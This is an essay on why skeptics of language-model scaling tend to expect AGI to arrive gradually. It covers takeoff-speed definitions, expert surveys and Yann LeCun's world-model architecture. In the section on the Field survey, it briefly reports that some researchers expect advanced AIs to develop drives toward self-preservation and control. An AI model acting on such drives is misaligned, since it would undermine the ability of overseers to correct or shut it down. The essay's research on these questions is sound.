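# Why most skeptics of language-model scaling expect gradual rather than sudden AGI

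## What scaling skeptics claim, and what "gradual" and "sudden" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do or learn roughly any intellectual task a person can. The companies trying to build it have put most of their effort into large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Scaling skeptics think that improving language models mainly by adding computing power, data and training will not by itself produce AGI. Well-known skeptics include the AI researchers Yann LeCun, François Chollet and Andrej Karpathy, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the physicist David Deutsch. Most scaling skeptics also expect AGI to arrive gradually. The two opinions are held together so often that they can be mistaken for one. People seldom ask whether doubt about scaling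 is itself a reason to expect a gradual arrival.

### Language models and the scaling thesis

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It writes by picking a likely continuation, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities come from a neural network, in effect a huge formula with billions of adjustable numbers. Training means finding good values for those numbers.

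Developers train language models in two main stages. The first, pretraining, is a kind of imitation in which the network predicts each next word in trillions of words of text, most of it written by people. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the network's numbers to make the words that actually came next more probable. The network learns grammar and geography without anyone programming them in, because they help it predict the next word.

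Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a bug in a program, and a grader scores the attempt. Training then makes the steps behind high-scoring attempts more likely. A model can find methods this way that no human text contained, but only if there is a way to score its attempts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that recent gains had sped up mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, and warned that other kinds of work may not have seen the same acceleration.

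Pretraining with more text, more computing power and a bigger network reduces a language model's prediction error along a smooth curve, and developers can forecast a larger model's error before they build it. The scaling thesis is the much stronger claim that more of the same, including reinforcement learning and ordinary engineering, leads to AGI without a new paradigm, meaning a fundamentally different way of building AI.

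Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that over 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work). Byrnes doubts this, for reinforcement learning as much as for pretraining. In Byrnes's view, language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which quickly brings them to existing human knowledge but gives them no obvious way to go much beyond it. Byrnes also points to an older paper on scaling laws that plotted two network designs and got two separate curves. Because a smooth curve is specific to one method, anyone who expects a different method to produce AGI can't use the language-model curve to predict how fast that method will improve.

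### Where AI stands in December 2026

Many of the skeptics' best-known statements are more than a year old, which is a long time in this field. A common measure of AI capability is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* estimated the best model's time horizon at about 50 minutes. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

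Time horizons have known faults as a measure of AI progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that thirty-minute tasks are barely harder for an AI than two-minute tasks. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth in time horizons look less impressive, but the growth since March 2025 has been above thirty minutes.

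A bigger worry is that the tasks leave out work that calls for judgment. When METR tried such work, the results were poor, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff judged none of the AI evaluations that models designed to be useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do report improvement on hard-to-score tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. The trend is real and steep, but it overstates how much messy office work a model can take over.

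The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics until last month. The conjecture is that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that this gives the best possible control over how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he found with Claude, the company's language model. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes Alpöge's account, in which he steered the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification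 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after several independent checkers had accepted it.

The proof complicates some older arguments. Byrnes had argued that a fairly simple idea about intelligence might lie undiscovered for decades, just as the Riemann hypothesis had remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize and the promise of eternal fame. That argument can survive without the example. Byrnes's expectation that language models will stay research aids, in the same category as code editors and search engines, looks much weaker than it did. But the proof doesn't settle whether scaling reaches AGI. Mathematics with a proof checker is about the best case for reinforcement learning, whereas Byrnes's own example of what AGI should manage is to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help.

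### Three claims that people run together

A reader who hears that language models are "a dead end" may come away with three beliefs:

1. Scaling will not reach AGI.
2. AGI is therefore far off.
3. AGI will arrive gradually.

If language models can't scale to AGI, it follows that AGI is far off only if whatever they lack will take a long time to find. It might, but it might also already be in an obscure preprint. Byrnes guesses that AGI is 5 to 25 years away, but admits that nobody really knows.

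A long wait for AGI implies little about how suddenly it will arrive. People who share a view of scaling also disagree about speed. Byrnes thinks scaling will fail and expects superintelligence to appear abruptly. AI 2027 predicts that scaling will more or less succeed, and it also predicts radical change in the world within months. Other forecasters who are just as confident in scaling expect smooth progress over years. A scaling skeptic who expects a gradual arrival therefore needs a further argument, either about how the missing piece would be found or about how the world would absorb it.

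### Two things that can be gradual

"Gradual" has two meanings in these disputes. AI progress is *gradual in capability* if each new system is only somewhat better than the last, up to and beyond AGI. It is *gradual in effects* if the economy and society change over decades, however fast the systems improve.

An AI system's capabilities can improve suddenly even if its effects are gradual, and the reverse is also possible. Software that reads medical scans might go from useless to better than any radiologist in a single year, but hospitals might need twenty years to approve it, insure it and rebuild their routines around it. Or the software could get slightly better every year for twenty years while regulators forbid its use, and then every hospital could switch to it within months of the ban being lifted.

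A *sudden jump*, the opposite of gradual progress in capability, is a move from unimpressive to human-level or beyond within about two years, with little warning. A critic who says that firms adopt new technology slowly gives a reason to expect gradual effects, but not a reason to doubt a sudden jump in a laboratory.

### Two ways to measure takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. People use the labels for its speed inconsistently. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. Many people now use "slow" for takeoffs that Bostrom would have called moderate.

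Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3% annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires roughly 19% annual growth, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano expects the slower doubling to come first because merely very powerful AI should exist before incredibly powerful AI does, and should already be speeding up growth. Economic history mostly fits this pattern. AI Impacts looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found only two candidates, both before 3000 BC, where any estimate of output is rough.

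Slow in this sense can still be alarming to live through. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* imagines AI that substitutes perfectly for human workers and whose output triples every year. With human output fixed at 100, the numbers run like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
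| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. Output doubles within a single year only after that. Christiano's test therefore classifies this case as "slow", even though AI was adding only a tenth to human output three years before the end.

The other measure is the time from when a kind of AI becomes clearly relevant to AGI to when it is superintelligent. Byrnes calls a method "clearly relevant" when, roughly, many people see it as a near-term path to AGI or use it widely for intellectual work. He estimates zero to two years, counting from an even earlier point, when the method still looks irrelevant. Language models became clearly relevant some time ago, so if they do become superintelligent, their takeoff will have taken years by this measure. Scaling skeptics expect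 AGI to come from a kind of AI that hasn't been built yet, so for them the relevant period hasn't started.

The chance of a fast takeoff depends on where the takeoff is defined to start and finish. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives about a 50% chance that less than three years will pass between AI that can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and AI that can do all of them. The same forecast gives about a 30% chance of a takeoff that short if the 20% and 100% thresholds apply only to tasks in AI research.

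Christiano's test tracks AI's economic effects, while elapsed time tracks its capability, so the two measures can give different results. If AI improves in small steps for fifteen years while firms hardly use it, and the eventual superintelligence then doubles world output in a year, the change counts as fast under Christiano's test because no four-year doubling came first. If adoption is so slow that output never doubles even in four years, Christiano's prediction fails, though the effects were very gradual.

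### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom also offered a rough formula for what sets the speed:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making AI better, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. Neither has an agreed unit, so the formula can help us think about progress but can't forecast it. Made-up numbers show how it works. If a field puts in 100 researcher-years of effort a year and each point of capability takes 50, the field gains 2 points a year. If effort grows tenfold to 1,000 and the effort needed per point also grows tenfold, to 500, the field still gains 2 points a year. Progress therefore stays gradual however much funding increases effort, as long as the effort needed per point rises in proportion.

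There are two ways to get to 20 points a year. One is for total research effort to grow faster than the effort each point requires. AI systems take over the research and raise total effort to 10,000, while a point requires 500. This is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes better AI, and the AI 2027 forecasters expect it to produce a fast takeoff. It may already be starting. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

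Alternatively, effort stays at 100 and a new method cuts the effort needed per point from 50 to 5. Byrnes expects this. Byrnes thinks that once the right method does anything impressive, superintelligence is perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research away, which thirty people could complete within a year. Byrnes reads AI 2027 as putting the same gap at millions of person-years. An overhang, meaning existing computing power, data or money that a new method could use at once, would speed up progress further.

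In these terms, a scaling skeptic holds that recalcitrance on the language-model path is too high for that path to reach AGI. This leaves open how high recalcitrance will be on whatever path replaces language models. The skeptic should expect gradual progress if the new path needs a dozen separate inventions, each as hard as the last, but a jump if it needs only one and the rest is easy.

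## Do most scaling skeptics expect gradual AGI? What the surveys show

Judging by the best-known critics, most scaling skeptics expect gradual AGI. But no large survey appears to have asked the same people both whether scaling will reach AGI and how suddenly AGI will arrive. Separate surveys cover each question, and a few small studies examine which beliefs about AI go together. This evidence makes it plausible that most scaling skeptics expect a gradual arrival, but gives little reason to think they expect it because they doubt scaling.

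### How many researchers doubt scaling

In the most quoted survey result, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The figure comes from a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society for AI researchers, for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Two thirds of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

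The survey question covered every current approach to AI, but the press reported the answers as being about language models. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% of 475 researchers doubted the scaling of large language models, and Fortune (2025) cited the survey as a sign that most academics side with LeCun. This difference doesn't weaken the skeptics' case, because anyone who thinks all current approaches will fail must also think language models will. The vagueness of "scaling up" is a bigger problem. Someone who expects today's models to reach AGI with some years of ordinary engineering could reasonably have answered "unlikely", even though the scaling thesis includes ordinary engineering.

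The 76% probably also comes from far fewer than 475 people, because AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning, 36% chose the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems with bodies). If a similar share chose the AGI questions, between 150 and 260 people answered them.

A smaller survey had similar results. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a large machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. Only 27% agreed that "existing ML paradigms can produce AGI". Field set a high bar, defining AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and some of the other 73% were neutral. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.40, people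 in industry 2.29 and AI safety researchers 3.57. So the doubt isn't confined to universities, though only about 18 of the respondents worked in industry.

Both surveys came before time horizons grew from under an hour to more than a day, so the share of doubters may have fallen a good deal since.

### How fast researchers expect takeoff to be

The largest survey with questions about speed dates from October 2023, when Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked what would happen after "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answers were:

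| Outcome | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans in all professions | 10% | 60% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress worldwide | 20% | 80% |

Another question described the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which recursive self-improvement makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument an "even chance" of being broadly correct. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that about 300 people answered each question on the explosion argument and on vastly better AI. The median answers had hardly changed since 2016.

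The 10% figure is the best evidence that researchers lean toward a gradual takeoff, since it means at least half of them gave a two-year leap to vastly superhuman AI a chance of 10% or less. It is somewhat hard to reconcile with the even chance for the explosion argument. The two questions differ in time span and in whether they concern AI or technology generally, but wording had large effects elsewhere in the same survey. Respondents gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation of every *occupation* only by 2116. Their answers about speed could depend just as much on wording.

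The questions also can't settle whether AGI will *arrive* gradually, because they cover only progress after high-level machine intelligence exists, when any sudden jump to human level would already be over. A researcher might expect AI to stagnate until 2040, then a breakthrough that produces human-level machines in six months, then slow progress for decades. That researcher would give a low answer to the two-year question and look like a gradualist.

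An older poll, from 2012 and 2013, gave similar answers about speed. According to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025), the median respondent gave superintelligence a 10% chance of following human-level AI within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) objects that people who answer surveys about AGI already tend to think AGI is a serious topic. Only 31% of those invited responded, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters. If this skewed the answers, it was probably toward a fast takeoff, in which case researchers as a whole were even more gradualist than the poll suggests.

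### What forecasters expected in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) and members of the public. In November and December 2025, it asked them a round of questions based on the idea that AI research done by AI could set off an explosion of capabilities. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the value of top AI companies per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by the end of 2040, and the capacity of the largest data centers in 2030 to be 2.6 times its 2024 level. These forecasts look more like healthy industry growth than an explosion, but they are indirect evidence because they concern effects more than capability.

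The experts have also underestimated AI progress. They predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time the institute published the results. Experts who underestimate how fast AI improves from month to month may well underestimate the speed of takeoff too.

The panel gave its AGI dates in a later round, in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that happens,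 the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster's date was 2047.

The 26 years between 2039 and 2065 measure how unsure the experts are about when AGI will arrive, not how long they expect the transition to take. Someone certain that AGI will appear overnight, but with no idea in which decade, would give an equally wide range.

Another of the panel's results has caused confusion about speed. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say in 2030 that the world most resembles a "rapid" progress scenario, while 28% will choose a "slow" one. These are guesses about how other panelists will vote, not probabilities, and the institute revised its write-up after critics pointed this out. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal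 Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) also objects that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI by the end of 2030. The scenarios describe how far AI has progressed by a fixed date, so steady progress until 2030 and a sudden jump to the same level in 2029 would fit the same scenario.

### Whether the two doubts go together

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the closest thing to a study of one group's views on both scaling and the pace of AGI. It draws on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 people: seven researchers at frontier AI companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics and five others. Most of those at the companies thought incremental improvements could lead to AI that automates AI research. Academics more often saw fundamental obstacles that would require conceptual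 breakthroughs, and were also more skeptical of explosive growth.

So the two doubts seem to cluster, at least by workplace. But only 25 of the 182 people invited accepted, so the sample is small and far from random. A pattern between groups also needn't hold for the individuals in them. One professor, for example, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. Two scientists at the companies disagreed about speed. One defended the term "singularity" for a point beyond which the future can't be seen, while the other said of self-improvement that "to me, it seems much more gradual."

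The interviews also show how doubt about language models can be mistaken for doubt about sudden progress in general. One PhD student thought current language models couldn't come up with paradigm-shifting ideas. That is a good reason to doubt that these models will set off an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't apply to AI built on such an idea once someone has had it. A scaling skeptic who is asked whether an intelligence explosion is likely may answer with today's systems in mind, and the survey will then count them as expecting gradual progress.

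*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the arguments people make about AI risk in public debate, found ten speakers who argued that an AI catastrophe is not imminent or credible because current progress is narrow and gradual, with no visible path to sudden human-level AGI. This reasoning works for the current path but doesn't address the possibility of a different one.

Field's survey gives a reason to doubt that views on scaling fit neatly into a larger worldview. Field found two clusters of belief. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the second expect advanced AIs to develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The clusters consisted of the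 five statements with the strongest correlations, and the statement that existing methods can produce AGI was not one of them. One respondent said the top misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe "are talking exclusively about LLMs". Field didn't ask about takeoff speed, so the survey can't show which cluster, if either, a belief in gradual progress belongs to.

Without a survey that asks the same researchers about both scaling and the pace of progress, separate figures can only give a range for the share of skeptics who expect gradual progress. Suppose that 76 out of 100 researchers doubt scaling, as in the AAAI survey, and that 50 of the same 100 expect gradual progress. Then between 26 and 50 researchers hold both views, which is 34% to 66% of the skeptics, so "most" might be wrong. "Most" is certain to be right only if more than 62 of the 100 expect gradual progress.

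Even then, the skepticism might have nothing to do with it. Suppose 70 of the 100 are gradualists. All of these cases fit:

| Case | Gradualists among the 76 skeptics | Gradualists among the 24 others |
|---|---|---|
| No connection | 53 (70%) | 17 (71%) |
| Skeptics more gradualist | 70 (92%) | 0 (0%) |
| Skeptics less gradualist | 46 (61%) | 24 (100%) |

In every row, most skeptics expect gradual progress, even where doubting scaling makes a person *less* likely to expect it. To show that the doubt matters, we would have to compare skeptics with people who believe in scaling, who are also divided about speed. A useful survey would ask each person about scaling, how long AI will take to go from unimpressive to human-level, and how long it will take to go from there to superintelligence. It would also state that the AI could come from any method.

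### Why famous critics are a poor sample

The impression that scaling skeptics are gradualists comes mostly from a handful of people who write essays, give interviews and argue online. Even a random sample that small would be weak evidence. If seven of eight randomly chosen skeptics expected AGI to arrive gradually, the 95% confidence interval for the share among all skeptics would run from about 47% to nearly 100%.

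Famous critics are not a random sample of skeptics. Journalists and podcast hosts prefer guests with a clear position, so they are less likely to invite a researcher who thinks scaling will fail but has no idea how fast its successor will improve. Many of the critics also became known by arguing against predictions of imminent superintelligence, so people who reject every part of those predictions are overrepresented. Someone who doubts language models but fears a sudden jump is usually counted among the worried rather than the skeptics. The critics also read and answer one another, so their eight opinions provide less evidence than eight independent ones would.

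Researchers have misjudged their own field in this way before. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed specialists in language processing in May and June 2022, asking for their own opinions and for guesses about their colleagues' answers. The specialists greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that scaling could solve real-world problems. They worked alongside the people whose views they were guessing, so they had far more evidence about those views than someone who knows scaling skeptics from podcasts.

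## Yann LeCun: many missing parts, so no single moment of arrival

Yann LeCun is probably the best-known scaling skeptic. He built the convolutional neural network, a design for recognizing images, in the late 1980s, and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He left Meta after twelve years as its chief AI scientist to found AMI Labs, which works on an alternative to language models (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain. He dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is quite specialized, and usually says "human-level AI" instead.

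LeCun expects human-level AI to arrive gradually because he thinks it needs several inventions that nobody has made yet, so no single discovery would be enough. This argument depends on his doubt about scaling, because if larger language models were enough, those inventions wouldn't be needed. But his own design assigns most of the missing abilities to one component, which makes a sudden jump easier to imagine than he allows.

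### What language models lack

LeCun thinks language models work because text is unusually easy to predict. A vocabulary is finite, so a network can give every word a probability. Video is far harder to predict. Even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 dots has 2^100 possible versions, about 10^30, and a real video frame has far more dots, in color. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview by the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun says that a probability distribution over all possible frames is mathematically intractable. Some developers cut frames into small squares and treat each square like a word, but LeCun thinks this works badly because too much of what happens next depends on details missing from the earlier frames.

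LeCun thinks people get most of their common sense from watching the world and acting in it. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) argued that much of this knowledge appears in no text at all, so a language model picks up only a shallow version. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* quotes and checks one of his favorite comparisons. A language model's training text would take a person 170,000 years to read, but LeCun thinks a four-year-old has taken in more information through sight.

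LeCun's other complaints are about memory and planning. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asked for systems with consistent memory that can plan actions, possibly at several levels, to reach an objective. He sees planning as a kind of search, in which a person imagines several actions, predicts the result of each and picks the best. A pure language model only writes one word after another. Some newer systems generate many answers and use a second network to pick the best one, but LeCun calls this a very primitive form of search and says these systems are no longer pure language models. He would rather have systems search through possible states of the world than through strings of words.

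### The proposed replacement

LeCun's 2022 paper sketches a machine with six modules:

- **Perception** turns signals from cameras and other sensors into an estimate of the current state of the world.
- **The world model** fills in what the sensors missed and predicts what will happen next, including what a given action would change.
- **The cost module** gives each state a number for how bad it is for the machine. Part of it is hard-wired, like pain or hunger, and part of it learns to predict future costs.
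- **Short-term memory** stores past, present and predicted states with their costs.
- **The actor** proposes sequences of actions.
- **The configurator** sets up the other modules for the task at hand and divides a large task into subgoals.

To choose an action, the machine estimates the state of the world. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts where they would lead, and the cost module scores the result. The actor then changes the sequence to lower the predicted cost. When the actor can't find a better sequence, the machine carries out only the first action or two, observes the world again and repeats the process. Control engineers have planned with predictive models since the 1950s. LeCun hopes that a machine could learn such a model for itself, mostly through observation.

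His design for the world model is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Suppose *x* is a video clip of a car approaching a fork in the road, and *y* is a clip of what happens next. One network, called an encoder, turns *x* into a list of numbers, *s_x*. Another encoder turns *y* into *s_y*. A third network predicts *s_y* from *s_x*. Because a JEPA doesn't have to generate the next frame, its encoders can leave out the trees beside the road and keep only the car's position, direction and speed.

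The car might turn either way, so the predictor gets an extra input, *z*, for whatever the first clip leaves open. LeCun calls the prediction error the energy:

E = D(*s_y*, Pred(*s_x*, *z*))

Here D measures how far the prediction is from the truth. In this example, the left branch is −1, the right branch is +1, and both are equally likely. Without *z*, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0, which is halfway between the branches and wrong whichever way the car goes. With *z*, the network can predict −1 when *z* is 0 and +1 when *z* is 1, so one of its two predictions will be right. Early video predictors had no such variable, and their predictions were blurry.

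Training a JEPA could fail if both encoders put out the same constant whatever the clip shows, because every prediction would be perfect but the system would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. To prevent it, LeCun proposes training the encoders so that *s_x* and *s_y* carry as much information as possible about their clips, while *s_y* stays easy to predict from *s_x*. Training should also minimize the information in *z*, or the predictor could copy the answer from it.

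LeCun would then stack JEPAs in a hierarchy. The lower levels would predict the next moment in detail, and the higher ones would drop more detail to predict further ahead.

Predicting in this abstract space is also much faster. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that a JEPA called V-JEPA 2-AC takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, while planning by generating pixels takes about 4 minutes.

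LeCun acknowledged that the design was incomplete. He called the configurator the "most mysterious" part and did not explain how it could learn to find subgoals. He also described the memory only vaguely, and didn't know whether anyone could train a hierarchical JEPA from video. He expected the work to take many years.

### AMI Labs in late 2026

AMI Labs, based in Paris, announced a $1.03 billion seed round on March 10, 2026, at a valuation of about $4.5 billion, according to Sacra's *AMI Labs*. Alex LeBrun is chief executive and LeCun is executive chairman. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* describes the company's partnership with Nabla, a healthcare company.

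Researchers in and around LeCun's circle have been working on the problems he listed in 2022. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, presents a JEPA that trains stably from raw pixels. *H-JEPA* (2026), from October, addresses hierarchy with a method for learning world models at several levels together. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) applies JEPAs to self-driving cars. But Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported in June that the circle's latest preprints supported the basic idea but also showed that current models are brittle.

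So far, this looks like the gradual progress LeCun predicted. But it is all progress toward a working method, and the dispute is about what happens after someone finds one.

### Several missing parts, or mainly one?

LeCun ruled out a sudden arrival of AGI before he had published much of an argument against it. In April 2023 he argued on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. A commenter on *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* quotes LeCun as saying that a "hard takeoff", a very fast rise in AI capability, was "utterly impossible". The commenter also found Yudkowsky's version crazy, but thought LeCun went too far because he seemed to be rejecting even takeoffs that last months, which the commenter considered more than 10% likely.

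In the same exchange, LeCun compared debating AI's dangers before anyone had a semi-credible design to discussing the sex of angels. If he was right that no such design existed, it's hard to see how he could be certain how fast one would improve.

LeCun gave his reasons at length on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said human-level AI is "not going to be an event" in which someone discovers a secret, turns on a machine and has AGI. In his view, researchers first need systems that learn how the world works from video, then systems with large memories, then systems that reason and plan. These systems must also work together, plan at several levels and adapt to different situations. He thought this would take "at least a decade and probably much more", partly because researchers would run into problems they couldn't yet see.

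This argument depends on language models failing, and it is mostly about *when* human-level AI will arrive. The parts could take fifteen years to build and still produce a sudden jump when the last one starts working. This could happen in LeCun's design because the modules depend on one another. An excellent actor module is useless if the world model mispredicts the result of every action, so a machine with five good modules and one bad one might look unimpressive.

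The parts may not arrive separately either. A working world model would cover several of them at once:

| Missing ability | Would a working world model supply it? |
|---|---|
| Grasp of the physical world | Yes, that is its purpose |
| Common sense | Probably; LeCun speculates that common sense emerges from world models |
| Planning | Mostly; the machine also needs a goal and a way to search |
| Planning at several levels | Only if the world model has a working hierarchy |
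| Memory | No, the design has a separate module for it |
| Dividing a task into subgoals | No, that is the configurator's job |

LeCun more or less accepts the third row. He told Manyika that with a world model "you can do reasoning and planning". The last two rows are real gaps, but language models might help to fill them, since they already write step-by-step plans and keep notes to consult later. LeCun would object that these plans consist of words and have no grounding in the physical world. But a world model could check each step, and a company in a hurry would accept an inelegant combined system.

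A shortage of computing power might once have slowed all this down. In 2024 LeCun told Fridman that matching a human brain would take roughly 100,000 to a million GPUs, the chips that train most AI, and that this might be possible within a couple of decades. xAI's Colossus data center reached the lower figure later that year. Companies built such data centers largely for language models, but they could use them to train a world model as soon as someone found a method that scaled. LeCun's argument doesn't address this overhang, in which the hardware is available before the method.

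LeCun knows better than most people how hard video is to predict, having worked on it for at least ten years before language models took off. Video prediction still works much less well than text prediction. But he also told Manyika that he was surprised when such a simple kind of prediction worked so well for text. The same could happen with video. I would not call that likely in any given year, but "utterly impossible" is much too strong.

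### A cat before a person

LeCun also told Fridman that researchers will first build systems with all the characteristics of human-level intelligence, but only as smart as a cat or a parrot, and then work their way up, adding guardrails along the way. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes him comparing this to the way engineers made cars and airplanes safer by repeated refinement.

AI doesn't have to develop in this order. Language models learned to pass exams and prove theorems without a cat's grasp of the physical world. If they did reach AGI, they would have skipped cat-level intelligence, so this reason for expecting gradual progress also holds only if they fail to reach it.

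Even if LeCun is right about the order, the cat-level stage might be short. The description of *EP20* (2025), a December interview on the podcast The Information Bottleneck, gives his view that the hardest problem in AI is reaching the intelligence of a dog, not that of a human. If most of the difficulty comes before dog level, the rest should be comparatively easy. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be high up to dog level and lower after it, which would favor a jump. Developers would also have a head start that evolution lacked, since they already have machines that handle language.

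LeCun could answer that the remaining distance is still long, even if each step is easier. He might be right, but he would need to say how many years he expects between a dog-level machine and a human-level one. Ten years would make progress in capability gradual, but with only one or two, a dog-level machine would give people little warning of a human-level one.

### No one holds a secret

LeCun thinks human-level AI is too hard for any one group to build alone. He told Manyika that nobody has "a monopoly on good ideas" and that it is "complete BS" to think ten people working in secret will build AGI within a few years. In his view, a problem this hard needs a whole scientific community to publish, check and improve ideas, as deep learning did for decades.

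Part of LeCun's argument would hold even if scaling worked, since ten people working in secret still couldn't afford the computers. But his claim that the whole community must contribute depends on his doubt about scaling, because he bases it on the view that human-level AI is a scientific problem rather than a matter of engineering resources.

A sudden jump could still come from openly published work, because, as LeCun's own examples show, a published idea can spread fast. He says that within eighteen months of the first papers showing that deep learning improved speech recognition, basically every mobile speech recognizer used a neural network. Convolutional networks for image recognition spread within months. If someone published a working method for building a world model, many companies could act on it. In *From Words to Worlds*, Shimel (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Meta, Waymo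 and several others alongside AMI Labs. Open publication makes it less likely that one group gets far ahead, but it could speed up the whole field.

The field is also less open than LeCun would like. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a September TechCrunch article, names AMI Labs as an example of the secrecy. LeCun has said that secrecy slows researchers down, which would favor gradual progress, but secrecy would also give outsiders less warning of a breakthrough.

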